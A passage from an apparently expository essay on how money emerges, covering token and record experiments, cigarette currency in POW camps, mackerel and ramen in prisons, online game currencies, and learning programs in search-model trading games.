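The likely explanation is that records allow debt and tokens do not. Under the trading rule, a producer should turn away anyone without a positive balance. This is easy with tokens, because such a person has nothing to pay with. With records, a producer still gained a point for helping a freeloader, so many producers helped, and the freeloader's balance became more negative. The people who helped least earned the most under records and the least under tokens.

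Bigoni and colleagues express this as a formula. If p is the share of players who will help people with no positive balance, either out of kindness or to raise their own balance, the trading rule survives only if the discount factor is at least 0.375/(1 − p). With a discount factor of 0.75, p can be at most half. They classed 22% of players as this type when the game used tokens and 45% when it used records, and the second figure is close to the limit. As a check, they ran a version in which buyers without a token could create one. People helped less than under records, and the tokens stopped working as money.

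This is good evidence about one kind of record, but a weaker test of Kocherlakota's theorem, which assumes knowledge of full histories. Players in the experiment could not distinguish a partner who was one favour behind from one who was twenty behind. They also could not see whether a partner had been helping freeloaders, although earlier experiments suggest that records work best when they include that information. The experimenters withheld these details on purpose, because full histories in a group of eight would have let players recognise one another. A software log would usually record the full history.

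### Gift exchange against monetary exchange

In all these games, a token bought one unit of help. Duffy and Puzzello (2013), in *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange*, objected to Camera and Casari's fixed prices and limit on holdings, and suggested that groups of four may make it easier to rely on social norms. They used groups of 6 and 14 and let people bargain. In each period, a consumer asked a randomly chosen producer for some quantity of a good and could offer tokens for it. Everyone then met in a central market, where they could sell another good to replenish their tokens. After each period, the game had a 5/6 chance of continuing.

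Producers accepted 51% of offers in the groups of 6 and 41% in the groups of 14. More than 95% of accepted offers included tokens, although gifts were allowed and could in theory have led to better results. The best quantity to trade was 6 units, and theory predicted 4 if people relied on tokens. The average was 4.16 in the groups of 6 and 3.51 in the groups of 14. In groups without tokens, people gave one another small amounts, closer to no trade than to the best outcome, and were significantly worse off. Tokens therefore raised welfare here, whereas in Camera and Casari's groups of four they only changed who got help.

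Jiang and colleagues point out that money is not essential in either experiment, because credit could in principle support the best outcome. The experiments therefore show that tokens help people coordinate, not that trade requires them. Jiang and colleagues also doubt that a random ending solves the problem of the final step. Subjects know the laboratory will close eventually, so it is hard to be sure why they accept tokens.

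Another worry is that students may trade tokens only out of habit, because they use money every day. The experimenters used neutral words such as "ticket", and in the comparison of tokens with records, tokens reduced help in the first game and raised it only later. The survey by Bigoni and colleagues describes a more convincing test, in which each of the eight players started with five tokens and so had little reason to earn more. By the last game, people traded help for tokens in only 13.7% of the meetings where they could, less than habit alone would have produced. Overall help fell to 14.6%, far below the 47.1% in groups with no tokens, so a failed currency can leave people helping each other less than they would without one.

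*Introducing New Forms of Digital Money* (Camera, 2021) reports that when holding a token earned a point or two per period, people hoarded tokens instead of spending them. No stable monetary system formed, even though each act of help created a surplus of 6 points. This counts against the search model's prediction that a mildly useful object is the hardest to keep from becoming money.

The experimenters gave these subjects a token with no other use, usually along with a button for exchanging it safely for help, so none of them had to invent a currency. The results show what people do with a token once they have it, but not whether they would pick out a currency from among ordinary goods.

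### What a shared log does in software

The subjects in these experiments were people, so any conclusions about software agents are inference. Many software systems have persistent identities and a log of who gave what to whom, which are what money stands in for. Bigoni and colleagues' survey reports a related game, also in groups of four, in which people cooperated 81.5% of the time when they could see their partners' identities and histories, and about 59% when they could not. A small population of agents that recognise one another may therefore have little use for a token. The information probably has to be free, though. When producers in another experiment had to pay to see a consumer's record, the rate of help was 37.5%, compared with 48.2% when no records were available.

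The same log makes credit easy to trade. If B gives A bread and C then gives B cloth because B has a positive balance, B has paid for the cloth with that balance, just as B could have paid with an IOU from A. The credits are a medium of exchange if most agents will supply goods to raise their balances because they expect others to honour them. A designer who bans currency but keeps a ledger may end up with a credit system. Looking only at which goods moved, the designer would see a few gifts and no good passing through a middleman.

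A ledger doesn't automatically become a currency. Players in the experiment who had one did not treat it as money, apparently because anyone could overdraw without limit. The obvious remedy for freeloading is to stop serving agents whose balance falls below some floor. Agents then have to earn credits before they can spend beyond that floor, which is the constraint that made tokens effective. This rule would turn the credits into a currency, even if the designer only meant to make sharing fair.

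Credit also depends on agents keeping the same identity. If an agent with a balance of −5 can open a new account at zero, it can escape its debt, and the log is a poor substitute for money. Tokens still work when agents can open new accounts, as long as those accounts start with no tokens.

Some barter-only rules exclude credit. If both sides of every swap must hand over goods at the same time, B cannot give A bread now and collect cloth from C later, however good the log is. (B could perhaps get around the rule by accepting a tiny amount of something in return.) A can still trade for cloth and then swap the cloth for bread. A designer who bans both gifts and promises in order to keep a market to pure barter may therefore make a commodity money more likely, because the ban removes the main alternative.

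## Which object becomes the currency: prisons, camps and online games

A designer who expects a commodity money to appear needs to know which commodity to watch. The search model suggests the good that costs least to store, but sometimes the same storage costs can support several different currencies. Prisons provide more evidence, because most forbid cash and limit what people may own to a short list, and many prisoners have described how they paid for services such as haircuts.

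### Cigarettes in a prisoner-of-war camp

*The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes the officers' camps in Italy and Germany where Radford spent part of the Second World War. Each normally held 1,200 to 2,500 people, who produced very little and earned no wages. Their captors supplied rations, and the Red Cross sent cigarettes and parcels of tinned milk, jam, butter, biscuits, tinned beef, chocolate and sugar. Everyone got roughly the same, so people traded mainly because their tastes differed.

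The camps' official money was the German mark, but the canteen sold so little for marks that people used them only to settle gambling debts. This left traders in much the same position as a barter-only rule would.

Soon after capture, prisoners stopped giving food and cigarettes away and began to swap them. A non-smoker might trade his cigarettes for a friend's chocolate. Exchange rates were inconsistent at first, and there were stories of a padre who set out with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and came back with both, plus a complete Red Cross parcel. Radford reports that by the end of a month, prisoners knew what everything was worth and quoted prices in cigarettes rather than in other goods.

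Cigarettes became generally accepted slightly later. In the permanent camp, people first walked through the bungalows shouting offers such as "cheese for seven" (cigarettes), then started posting them on notice boards. Only then was everyone, including non-smokers, willing to sell for cigarettes. The boards made cigarette prices public, so a non-smoker could see what the cigarettes he accepted would buy. In the theory, searchable listings make a currency less valuable, but a currency was still useful here because someone listed as having jam might not want your cheese.

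Laundrymen charged two cigarettes a garment, and a stall sold coffee at two a cup. A good pastel portrait cost thirty cigarettes and a shirt about eighty. In the permanent camps in Germany, an official shop sold goods only for cigarettes, with no barter allowed.

Prisoners smoked their currency, so its supply shrank and prices fell between deliveries. The Red Cross normally issued 25 or 50 cigarettes per man per week. In the early days, when nobody had reserves, prices fell towards Sunday night and jumped on Monday morning with the new issue. Later, several hundred thousand cigarettes might arrive within a fortnight, and prices soared, then sank as the stock ran out. Rumours also moved prices. One morning in March 1945, after word spread of a delivery, Radford sold a treacle ration for four cigarettes, having earlier failed to get three. By ten o'clock the rumour had been discredited, and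 nobody would buy treacle even for two.

In August 1944, supplies of food parcels and cigarettes both halved. The prisoners expected prices to stay the same, since there was half as much money for half as much food, but food prices fell a little. Radford attributes this to smokers cutting back on food more readily than on cigarettes. For example, a man who received 50 cigarettes might smoke 30 and spend 20. If he then received 25 and cut his smoking to 20, he would have only 5 to spend, so his spending would fall by three quarters while the food supply fell by half.

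Trade in the camp also followed Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good when both pass at the same value. Smokers preferred some brands, but in trade one cigarette counted the same as another, so people spent the poor ones and smoked the good ones. Then the Red Cross issued some pipe tobacco, giving one ounce in place of 25 cigarettes, though an ounce was enough to roll 30 by hand. People soon began breaking up machine-made cigarettes and re-rolling the tobacco, and the originals almost vanished from trade. Sellers responded by inspecting every cigarette and either refusing thin ones or asking for extra. Nobody could safely quote a price in cigarettes anymore, because the amount of tobacco in each one varied.

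Around D-Day, when supplies were plentiful, the prisoners opened a restaurant and tried paper money. The shop bought food with notes called Bully Marks, paying, for example, 45 for a tin of milk. Anyone could spend the notes in the shop or the restaurant, and the shop backed every note with food. A Bully Mark was worth one cigarette at first, and for a short time it looked as if it might replace cigarettes as the currency.

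The August cuts ended that. People would not give up scarce food for notes that bought snacks and tea, and the shop filled with dried fruit, chocolate and sugar that the restaurant couldn't use. The note fell to four-fifths of a cigarette, then further, until only the restaurant would take it. Because the notes were fully backed, holders eventually got full value, but they had to take it in cups of coffee or prunes, whether or not they wanted them. The shop had fixed the price of each food in Bully Marks while market prices moved, so sellers brought in whatever it overvalued and kept the rest, roughly as Gresham's law predicts.

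Red Cross cigarettes ran out in January 1945 and food parcels in February. As trade shrank, barter made up a growing share of it, with margarine swapped directly for treacle. This happened because too few cigarettes were left to serve as currency, not because anyone had banned their use.

Radford's camps were not unusual, since the official New Zealand war history, digitised by NZETC, records that cigarettes would buy anything in most of the German camps for non-officers. But a December 1945 newspaper article in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, says that cigarettes were not used as money in the First World War. It attributes the change to the spread of smoking, particularly among women. One newspaper article is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible because cigarettes were just as easy to count and carry in 1918, when fewer people wanted them.

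The camp is often cited as an example of commodity money, and Berg, in *Was "Cigarette-Money" in World War II POW Camps*, calls it perhaps the most convincing single case that supporters of that view cite. Radford thought the camp's economy arose from immediate needs and not from conscious imitation. That is hard to accept in full, because prisoners already knew how commerce worked outside the camp, and one stallholder employed a chartered accountant.

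### Cigarettes, stamps, fish and noodles in American prisons

Inmates in American prisons have used cigarettes as currency for much longer, and against the rules. Lankenau (2001), in *Smoke 'em If You Got 'em*, studied ten jails and six prisons in eight states at a time when many were restricting smoking. Six of the sixteen still allowed it. According to passages from the study quoted by Lorenzo (2010) in *Economics of grey and black markets*, those six forbade inmates to trade cigarettes or even give them away, but staff found the ban hard to enforce and seldom punished anyone. Cash was also forbidden, and inmates used cigarettes in its place.

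Some people held cigarettes without intending to smoke them. Freddie Nole, a Pennsylvania prisoner interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), gave up smoking in 1979 but kept a pack of cigarettes or a pouch of tobacco in his cell for the next forty years, so that he could trade for something he wanted if it came along. This is a clear case of indirect exchange, because he held the tobacco only to trade it.

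Federal prisons stopped selling tobacco in 2004 or 2006 (accounts differ). Former inmates told Scheck (2008), for the Wall Street Journal report *Mackerel Economics in Prison Leads to Appreciation for Oily Fillets*, that some prisoners were already switching to mackerel by then. Prison shops, known as commissaries, still sold the fish, but prisoners could not legally exchange it. *Mackerel* (2007), a blog post apparently by a federal inmate, says that the rules prohibited giving, lending or selling any item or service to another prisoner, and calls this "the most widely violated rule in prison". Prisoners caught bartering could end up in isolation. The trade continued anyway, and The Takeout's *Why Prisoners Pay Each Other In Fish* (2023) reported that Sam Bankman-Fried, convicted of fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was spending mackerel too.

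Scheck's sources said that prisoners used mackerel rather than tuna because it cost about a dollar and few people other than weightlifters wanted to eat it. But Shrem, who served time in the federal camp at Lewisburg, says in *MackerelCoin & My Socioeconomic Observations from Prison* that more people ate mackerel than tuna or chicken. They may both be right about different prisons. The disagreement matters because it concerns how useful a currency should be apart from its use in exchange. Mackerel would have run short, as Radford's cigarettes did, if everyone had eaten theirs, but if nobody had, its value would have depended entirely on the next person accepting it.

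Prisoners who used packets of mackerel as currency went on trading them as "money macks" after they expired, at about three years. A prisoner quoted by FEE, an American free-market foundation, said the expired packets kept 75% of the value of edible ones. So the mackerel had become close to token money, with perhaps a quarter of its value coming from the option of eating it. Because it started out as food, nobody had to be persuaded to be the first to accept a useless object.

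Supply was also limited. Each of Lewisburg's 467 inmates could buy at most 14 packets a week, so no more than about 340,000 (467 × 14 × 52) could enter circulation in a year. Shrem worried that this many would cause inflation, while the prisoner quoted by FEE credited the limit with keeping the value fairly stable. Which of them was right depends on how many packets the inmates ate. Either way, a purchase limit stops anyone from flooding the market, which makes an object more suitable as money.

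Shrem says people used mackerel for everyday payments but saved in stamps, which took up far less room and which they could mail home for their families to turn into dollars. Once the prison introduced email, fewer people wrote letters and stamps became harder to spend. In The Marshall Project's *How Being a Sports Bookie Helped Me Live Comfortably in Prison* (2016), a former bookmaker describes taking $7,000 in bets on one Sunday of football in a Mississippi prison where people used both stamps and mackerel instead of cash.

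The best-known academic study is by the sociologist Michael Gibson-Light, who spent a year in a men's state prison in the Sun Belt and interviewed nearly 60 inmates and staff. Marketplace (2016) reported that packets of instant ramen, or "soups", had overtaken tobacco as currency there, although the prison had no smoking ban. *Noodles Supplant Cigarettes as Prison Currency of Choice* (Everett-Haynes, 2016) reports that he attributed the change to cuts in the quality and quantity of prison food, which had left people hungry. The prison had changed its food supplier in the early 2000s, reduced portions and dropped weekend lunches, according to Quartz's *Ramen noodles have become a crucial currency in prisons*. Gibson-Light arrived more than a decade later, so his account of the cause depends partly on what people remembered. One inmate's remark to him, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's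 *Inmates using ramen as currency*, strongly suggests that inmates measured wealth in soups: "20 soups? Oh, that guy's doing good!"

Several other accounts give exchange rates. The Daily Beast's *With Cigarettes Banned in Most Prisons Gangs Shift From Drugs to Smokes* quotes a federal prisoner on the 1990s, and Prison Legal News covers Pennsylvania. The noodle prices come from Arnold's *Instant Ramen Has Become the Top Currency in American Prisons* (2016) and Fox News' *In America's Prisons, Ramen More Precious Than Cigarettes*.

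| Object | Commissary price | Reported exchange rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack of cigarettes | About $1 | One piece of chicken | The Daily Beast |
| Pack of cigarettes | $1 | A smuggled sandwich or a load of laundry | Prison Legal News |
| Mackerel | $1 to $1.20 | Two for a haircut | Scheck; *Mackerel* |
| Book of stamps | Not given | Half a book for a piece of fruit | Scheck |
| Packet of ramen | $0.59 | Five hand-rolled cigarettes worth $2 | Fox News |
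| Packet of ramen | $0.59 | Five for an $11 sweatshirt | Arnold |

Apart from the stamps, all these objects cost about a dollar or less, roughly the price of a small favour. When the cheapest cigarettes in Pennsylvania's prisons reached $6.78 a pack, prisoners earned at most a dollar an hour, so a pack was worth far too much to trade for a sandwich. Prison Legal News reports that the currency had begun to shift before the state announced its tobacco ban.

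The two ramen figures also imply that a packet was worth $2.00 and $2.20, more than three times its shop price. If everyone could buy as many packets as they liked, nobody would trade an $11 sweatshirt for $2.95 worth of noodles. Presumably many prisoners had no money in their accounts, or the sweatshirts were old. A designer can't assume that a good will trade at its official price.

### What prisoners did when the currency was banned

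Bans remove an object from ordinary use as money. Canada's federal prisons banned tobacco in 2008, and *The use of tobacco as gambling currency by federal offenders in Canada* compares a survey of 254 male offenders before the ban with one of 395 after it. The share of gamblers who staked tobacco fell from 28.6% to 2.3%. Fewer people reported gambling after the ban, though the two surveys used different samples.

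Demand for cigarettes survived, but Lankenau found that bans turned them from a currency into an expensive black-market commodity. Before a ban, one inmate spent about $15 a week on a carton of 200. Afterwards he paid $60 to $70 a week for three cigarettes a day, or roughly $3 each, about forty times the earlier price. Cigarettes that expensive were impractical for small payments such as laundry, especially when guards were looking for them. A prisoner writing in Filter's *Tobacco Bans in Our Prisons Are Rich Pickings for Me* says that being caught with cigarettes could mean 14 to 28 days in isolation. In the terms of the search model, the ban had sharply raised their storage cost.

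Arizona recently banned smoking in its state prisons, and a prisoner described the transition in Prison Journalism Project (2026). He stocked up on 20 pouches of tobacco at $4.25 each and sold three hand-rolled cigarettes for one ramen. When the commissary ran out of rolling papers, he raised the price to a dollar a cigarette, and sales went up. Near the end he could get between $15 and $50 in goods for a pouch. He traded one pouch for a fan, a lamp, new shoes, some food and a pair of headphones. He set prices in dollars, but his customers couldn't hand over dollars, so they paid in coffee, sodas and sausages. The dollar served only as a unit for prices, much like the beaver skins at Fort Yukon, so no single object had to take over from tobacco.

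Credit seems to have replaced tobacco in Washington State's prisons. Filter's *How Prison Smoking Bans Created a Health Crisis* quotes a prisoner who used to buy a tray of two corn dogs with a 42-cent box of tobacco, and reports that debt became the main currency after the 2004 ban. Most of this may have been ordinary lending, with no circulating IOUs, but the debts still had to be enforced. Skarbek (2014), in *The Social Order of the Underworld*, explains that prisoners create their own rules and institutions because no court or guard will settle a dispute over an illegal deal. In *What prisons can teach us about economics*, he adds that larger groups rely more on formal rules. Paying with a packet of fish settles the deal at once, a large advantage when the alternative is being in debt to a gang.

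England's closed prisons banned tobacco between 2015 and 2018 but sold e-cigarettes as a substitute. Jayes, Waddingham and colleagues (2023), in *A Qualitative Study of the Implementation and Continued Delivery*, interviewed 28 staff and health officials, who said that the prefilled vape capsules soon became currency. Prisons responded by limiting how many a prisoner could buy each week, and one prison let prisoners hold no more than ten. A couple of staff thought that prisoners mostly traded the strongest capsules, 18 mg, and that weaker ones fetched less, which would mean that prisoners had settled on a standard unit.

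Prison staff described a similar pattern in *Challenges associated with e-cigarette use by people in custody in Scottish prisons* (O'Donnell, Brown and colleagues, 2022). A prisoner who ran out would borrow one refill and owe two, and often couldn't afford them the following week. Tobacco had been easier to manage because people could lend a pinch of it, whereas the smallest e-cigarette loan was a whole refill or device. The change of currency therefore probably had the unintended effect of making small debts larger.

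Jayes and colleagues conclude that when tobacco is removed, prisoners just use something else they want as money. They cite the noodles, which are a poor example because Gibson-Light's prison had not removed tobacco. The capsules and the mackerel support the claim much better. A currency can also change without a ban, because the old object becomes too expensive or people start to want something else more.

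### Online games with an official coin

Players of some online games have adopted a second currency even though the designer had already provided one. The records are mostly players' wikis and forums, which are more reliable on what people traded than on exact exchange rates.

*Diablo II*, an action game that Blizzard released in 2000, pays players in gold. But a character can carry only 10,000 pieces per level, and the shops sell little that an advanced player needs. Players therefore priced good equipment in a rare ring, the Stone of Jordan, which takes up one square of the inventory and benefits almost any character. They used gems as small change. Bugs then let cheats duplicate the ring in large numbers, and it lost value. In 2003 Blizzard gave players a reason to get rid of their rings. When they had sold enough of them to the game's shopkeepers, a powerful monster appeared and dropped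 a valuable reward. Players later priced many items in high-level runes instead.

In *RuneScape*, the developer Jagex allowed coins but restricted their use. To stop people selling coins for real money, in December 2007 it began blocking most trades in which the official values of the two sides differed by more than a small amount. This also prevented players from selling an item at its market price when that price was too far above the official value. Suppose an item was officially worth 10 million coins but buyers would pay 12 million. The seller could balance the trade by adding "junk", meaning items that nobody would buy at their official value, with an official value of 2 million coins. The buyer could keep the junk to balance a later sale, so it served as a kind of money, though only for satisfying the rule. Jagex lifted the limits in 2011.

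The same game could not hold more than 2,147,483,647 coins in one stack, the largest number that fits in a signed 32-bit integer. This technical limit had the same effect as a deliberate cap. The rarest items cost more than a full stack, so players made up the difference with other goods, including spirit shards, which stacked in a single slot and had a well-known price in coins.

### A checklist for candidate currencies

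These cases have enough in common to suggest what to look for. The list below is seriously limited, however, because it comes almost entirely from currencies that worked. If prisoners tried paying each other in soap and soon gave up, probably nobody recorded it. Research on the bans themselves is also thin. An interviewee in The Marshall Project's *The Case for Smoking in Prison* (2015) complained of a "real paucity" of serious work. All these traders already understood money, so the list can help a designer rank objects but can't give the probability that agents will use any of them.

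| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Do many traders want it most of the time? | Stamps became harder to spend once prisoners had email |
| Does it keep? | Mackerel lasted for years, and people traded it even after it expired |
| Are the units alike and easy to check? | Hand-rolled cigarettes made it unsafe to quote prices |
| Does one unit match a common small purchase? | Pennsylvania's cigarettes lost ground as a pack became dearer |
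| Is new supply limited and fairly steady? | Irregular deliveries made camp prices swing, and copying devalued the Stone of Jordan |
| Will enough of it remain unconsumed? | The camp went back to barter when its cigarettes ran out |
| Can traders hold it and hand it over at low risk? | Tobacco bans made cigarettes a costly thing to carry |

The questions are not equally important. The supply of cigarettes was unsteady and smoking used them up, yet prisoners went back to them after trying paper money. The first question matters most at the start, when nobody can yet rely on others to accept the object, and matters less later, as the expired mackerel shows.

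Several objects will often be suitable as currency. Tuna has most of mackerel's advantages, and according to Scheck some prisons in the American West used it, along with PowerBars. Shrem mentions a watch repairer who might take only protein bars because he hated fish. A designer should therefore list the likely candidates, including those that would replace the first if it became unavailable.

Items in software have some of these properties by default. Digital apples don't rot unless someone programs them to, and every unit is identical. More of the items will therefore qualify as possible currencies than in a prison, and which one agents adopt will depend more on the remaining differences, such as how many agents seek each item and how fast new units appear.

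The list can be tried on Oklahoma's state prisons, where the outcome is not yet known. In March 2026 they began selling nicotine products, partly to reduce debt and contraband, after seizing 1,614 pounds of tobacco the year before, according to Filter's *Oklahoma Prisoners Can Now Buy “Jail Puff” Vapes and Pouches* (2026). A disposable vape costs $11.50, which is too much to trade for a haircut, and a buyer can't easily tell how much is left in a used one. Nicotine pouches come in packs of 21 for $10.50, or 50 cents each. If either becomes money, it will probably be the pouches, provided they keep well once the pack is open.

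## Whether learners find it: people and simple programs in the same trading game

Prisoners and players of online games already understood money, so we can't learn from them how hard it is to discover a currency through experience. Experimenters have studied this more directly by putting people, and programs that start with no idea of trade, into the circle of As, Bs and Cs. They set the costs and rewards so that the search model predicts which goods will become money.

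As before, the hard decision falls to the As, who can get bread sooner by taking cloth, the good that costs most to store.

### People take the cheap good and refuse the dear one

Duffy (1998), in *Monetary Theory in the Laboratory*, reviews the first experiments. Paul Brown published one in 1996, using a pool of 18 people with a third in each role. They played about 50 rounds, and before each one they stated what they would do in every possible meeting. Given the costs, As should always have accepted cloth, but only 31% of them offered to swap apples for it, while 99% of the Cs offered to swap their cloth for bread.

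Perhaps Brown's type A players knew too little about the market. Ochs and Duffy (1999), in *Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange*, therefore showed everyone how many traders of each type held each good, and let players see their partner's type and good before deciding. They ran two versions that differed only in the value of the good each player wanted. Each version had five sessions of 24 to 30 people, who played about 100 rounds on average.

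| Value of the wanted good | What theory tells As to do | As offering apples for cloth | Cs offering cloth for bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Refuse cloth | 30% | 97% |
| High | Accept cloth | 36% | 93% |

The difference between 30% and 36% was not statistically significant, so the As hardly reacted to a change that should have reversed their behaviour. Ochs and Duffy concluded that people mostly repeated what had worked before and gave little thought to how easily they could trade each good later.

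The later paper *Learning to Speculate* (Duffy, 2000) gives the numbers for the version in which As should accept cloth. The wanted good was worth 100 points, storage cost 1 point for bread, 4 for apples and 9 for cloth, and each game had a 90% chance of continuing after every round. The 5-point difference in storage cost between cloth and apples was well below the search model's cutoff of 12.4. In five sessions with 108 people, As offered to take cloth 23% of the time in the first half and 37% in the second. Bs offered bread for apples almost as often in the first half, 20% of the time, and 16% in the second, although this was always a mistake for them.

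An A also has very little evidence to learn from. If every other A refuses cloth, an A who also refuses it gets bread in one round out of six, or about 17 times in 100 rounds, while an A who accepts it gets bread in two rounds out of nine, or about 22 times. Luck alone typically moves the first figure by about four in either direction. A player could easily finish the session without noticing that accepting cloth was better, especially since the points only raised the chance of winning a $10 prize.

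In a follow-up study, the same experimenters added a token that nobody could make, consume or throw away. They gave it to some players of each kind at the start, and in one treatment it had no storage cost. According to Duffy's review, people accepted the token 80% to 95% of the time, even though in theory nobody ever had to, and they also kept using bread as a medium of exchange.

The published version, Duffy and Ochs (2002), *Intrinsically Worthless Objects as Media of Exchange*, makes this look like less of a success for money. People nearly always offered to take the token when it lowered their storage costs, but they often refused to trade it for a good that cost more to store, even where they should have according to the theory. We would expect both habits from people who simply prefer whatever costs least to store. A high acceptance rate therefore shows that people want to hold an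 object, but a designer has to check separately whether they spend it.

*Money, inflation tax, and trading behavior* (Babutsidze, Bonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in a version of the game with tokens. Storage cost 4, 10 and 20 points for the three goods and nothing for the token, but in some treatments the experimenters confiscated tokens at random. People readily accepted tokens when there was no confiscation. Confiscation made them less willing to trade the good with the lowest storage cost for a token, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that confiscation can change which goods are easy to trade, and so stop As from accepting cloth, but the experiment found no significant effect of this kind. People's acceptance of tokens also didn't depend on how many others held them. They seem to have responded to the direct cost of holding an object and largely missed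 how that cost affects the rest of the market.

People can be just as slow to abandon a currency that ought to fail. In an experiment by Kevin McCabe, which Duffy's review describes, players could buy goods with tickets in a game that everyone knew would last six rounds. The tickets had no other use, so the final-step problem should have stopped anyone from accepting one. People traded plenty of them anyway, and kept doing so over 10 to 20 repetitions of the game. Trade did not collapse from the first round until McCabe had brought the same group back for two more sessions, a week apart. By then they had played the game 45 times. Tickets were the only means of trade, which must have encouraged people to take them. Agents that learn from experience may therefore take a long time to reject a token, even in runs of fixed length.

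### Programs that keep score of their own rules

In 1990, the economists Ramon Marimon, Ellen McGrattan and Thomas Sargent had programs play the same game. The programs had no information about the storage costs, what other traders held, or even which good they themselves preferred. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an online lecture with code, recreates the experiments and explains how the programs learned.

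The 50 agents of each kind shared a classifier system, a collection of if-then rules with a running score for each. One rule might be "if I hold apples and my partner holds bread, offer to trade". Others contain wildcards, as in "whatever I hold, refuse". With three goods there are 72 possible rules for trading and 12 for consuming. When several rules fit the situation, the one with the highest score is used, and part of its score then goes to the rule used just before it. If an A eats bread, the reward first goes to the rule for eating bread, then some of it goes to the rule that led to the trade for bread, and over many rounds some can reach the rules behind still earlier decisions.

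With storage costs of 0.1 for bread, 1 for apples and 20 for cloth, and a reward of 100 for the wanted good, theory predicts that the As will refuse cloth and that bread will be the money. The programs learned to trade this way in QuantEcon's run of 1,000 rounds. The As always held apples, the Bs always held bread, and the Cs held bread about half the time, as the equilibrium requires.

Marimon and colleagues then raised the reward to 500. These agents aim for a high long-run average payoff, with no discounting, so accepting cloth is worthwhile if its extra storage cost is below 500 × 0.414/3, or about 69. The actual extra cost was 19. The As should have held cloth 29% of the time, but they never held it.

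QuantEcon's code shows that the problem was in the As' rules for eating. They had a very strong rule for eating bread, and for every other good the winning rule was also to eat it. An A who got cloth would therefore have eaten it, gained nothing and made more apples. The cloth would never have reached a B, so the rule for accepting cloth could not earn a good score.

Marimon and colleagues wrote that "patience requires experience" and blamed "too little experimentation". The agents are short-sighted until their scores approach long-run averages, which takes time. But early short-sightedness doesn't explain everything. In another setting, where apples were the cheapest good to store and two different sets of currencies were possible, the original programs seemed to have settled on the speculative pattern by round 500, but by round 1,000 they had almost completely moved to the fundamental one.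 QuantEcon's version made the same move within the first fifty rounds, so the speed depends on details of the programming.

The programs did much better with a token. Marimon and colleagues gave 48 tokens to 150 agents and raised the storage costs of the goods to 9, 14 and 29, while the token cost nothing to store. The agents started with random rules, and a genetic algorithm bred new rules by combining successful ones. After 1,250 rounds, A agents held tokens 46% of the time, B agents 21% and C agents 28%. In QuantEcon's version, all three kinds both accepted and spent them. Programs with no concept of money had made a useless object circulate, but they had a good reason to pick it up, since holding it instead of a good saved them at least 9 points a round even before anyone would take it in payment.

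When agents start with random rules, results vary a lot from run to run. QuantEcon warns that the agents sometimes fail to produce the rules they need within 2,000 rounds and hardly trade. So one run without a currency is poor evidence that a system won't develop one.

### Programs that learn more like people

Those programs are difficult to compare with people because the experiments with them used far more agents and rounds than are practical in a laboratory. Duffy (2000) addressed this by having people and programs play the same game, with the same numbers of traders and about 100 rounds.

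Duffy's programs always accept the good they want, so they only have to decide whether to take the good they neither make nor want. Each bases this decision on two scores, which for an A are one for apples and one for cloth. When an A swaps apples for bread, the apple score rises by the net gain. When a trader with bread refuses the apples, the apple score falls by what the A would have earned with cloth. The cloth score works the same way. The larger the difference between the scores, the more likely the A is to choose the good with the higher score.

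Early luck matters a lot under this rule. An A with no experience accepts cloth half the time. By Duffy's formula, having its apples refused once raises this to 69%, and swapping apples for bread once lowers it to 30%. Each choice also affects what the agent experiences next, so two identical programs can come to behave differently. By the end of a session, most As, human or artificial, either nearly always accepted cloth or nearly always refused it.

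Duffy then used the programs to look for versions of the game in which more As would accept cloth, and tested two of these versions on people. One had six As, four Cs and eight Bs, so As met more traders who wanted cloth. In the other, computers played all the Bs and Cs and never made mistakes.

| Version of the game | People accepting cloth (first half, second half) | Programs accepting cloth (first half, second half) |
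|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each kind | 23%, 37% | 19%, 32% |
| More Bs and fewer Cs | 46%, 64% | 40%, 67% |
| Computers play Bs and Cs | 69%, 71% | 62%, 73% |

Duffy ran the last two versions on programs before running them with people, and the programs predicted people's behavior well. But there were only two human sessions of each version. The two sessions with computer players had 16 people in total, and in the second half of those sessions one group accepted cloth 83% of the time and the other 53%.

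Duffy had told those 16 people exactly which goods the computers would accept, so they had no reason to worry about what others would do. They still refused cloth about three times in ten, which means uncertainty about other traders can't fully explain the refusals.

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Emergence of Money*, Lefebvre, Nioche and colleagues (2018) also had people play As among computerised traders, this time with 53 people. Accepting cloth was always the best strategy, but players accepted it 39% of the time on average. They started out fairly similar, then learned in opposite directions. Those who accepted cloth in more than half of their decisions increased their acceptance rate from 43% on the first trial to 86% on the last, while the others' rate fell from 34% to 9%.

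Lefebvre and colleagues fitted two learning models to these choices. The first was Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. A Q-learning agent can discover that cloth is useful, but only after accepting some by chance, paying to store it and trading it for bread. The second model also learns from missed opportunities. If an A fails to get bread for apples, it lowers the value it gives apples by what cloth might have earned in the same meeting, so cloth looks better by comparison before the A has ever held any.

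The second model fitted better. Among people who mostly accepted cloth, it predicted an acceptance rate of 76%, close to the actual 77%, while Q-learning predicted 67%. The estimated weight on missed opportunities was 0.21 for these people and 0.05 for the rest, and the groups didn't differ significantly in the model's other settings. Only two models were compared, but the result suggests a concrete difference between learners. In Marimon and colleagues' classifier systems, a refused offer changed no scores, so an A could offer apples to one B after another, be refused each time, and learn nothing.

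### How patience changes the decision

All these learners have to weigh a cost now against a reward later, and the discount factor determines how they do it. Suppose a good brings a reward of 1 with chance p at each step, and call the discount factor g. (It is the same quantity as β in the search model.) The good's value V is p, for the chance of a reward now, plus g(1 − p)V, for the chance of having to wait and try again. Solving V = p + g(1 − p)V gives

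V = p / (1 − g(1 − p))

If a medium of exchange has p = 0.2 and a trader's own product has p = 0.02, a trader who is offered the medium gains g times the difference in value between the two goods by switching, because the trader can't use either good until the next step.

| Discount factor | Value of own product | Value of medium | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.217 | 0.02 |
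| 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.333 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.169 | 0.714 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.996 | 0.04 |

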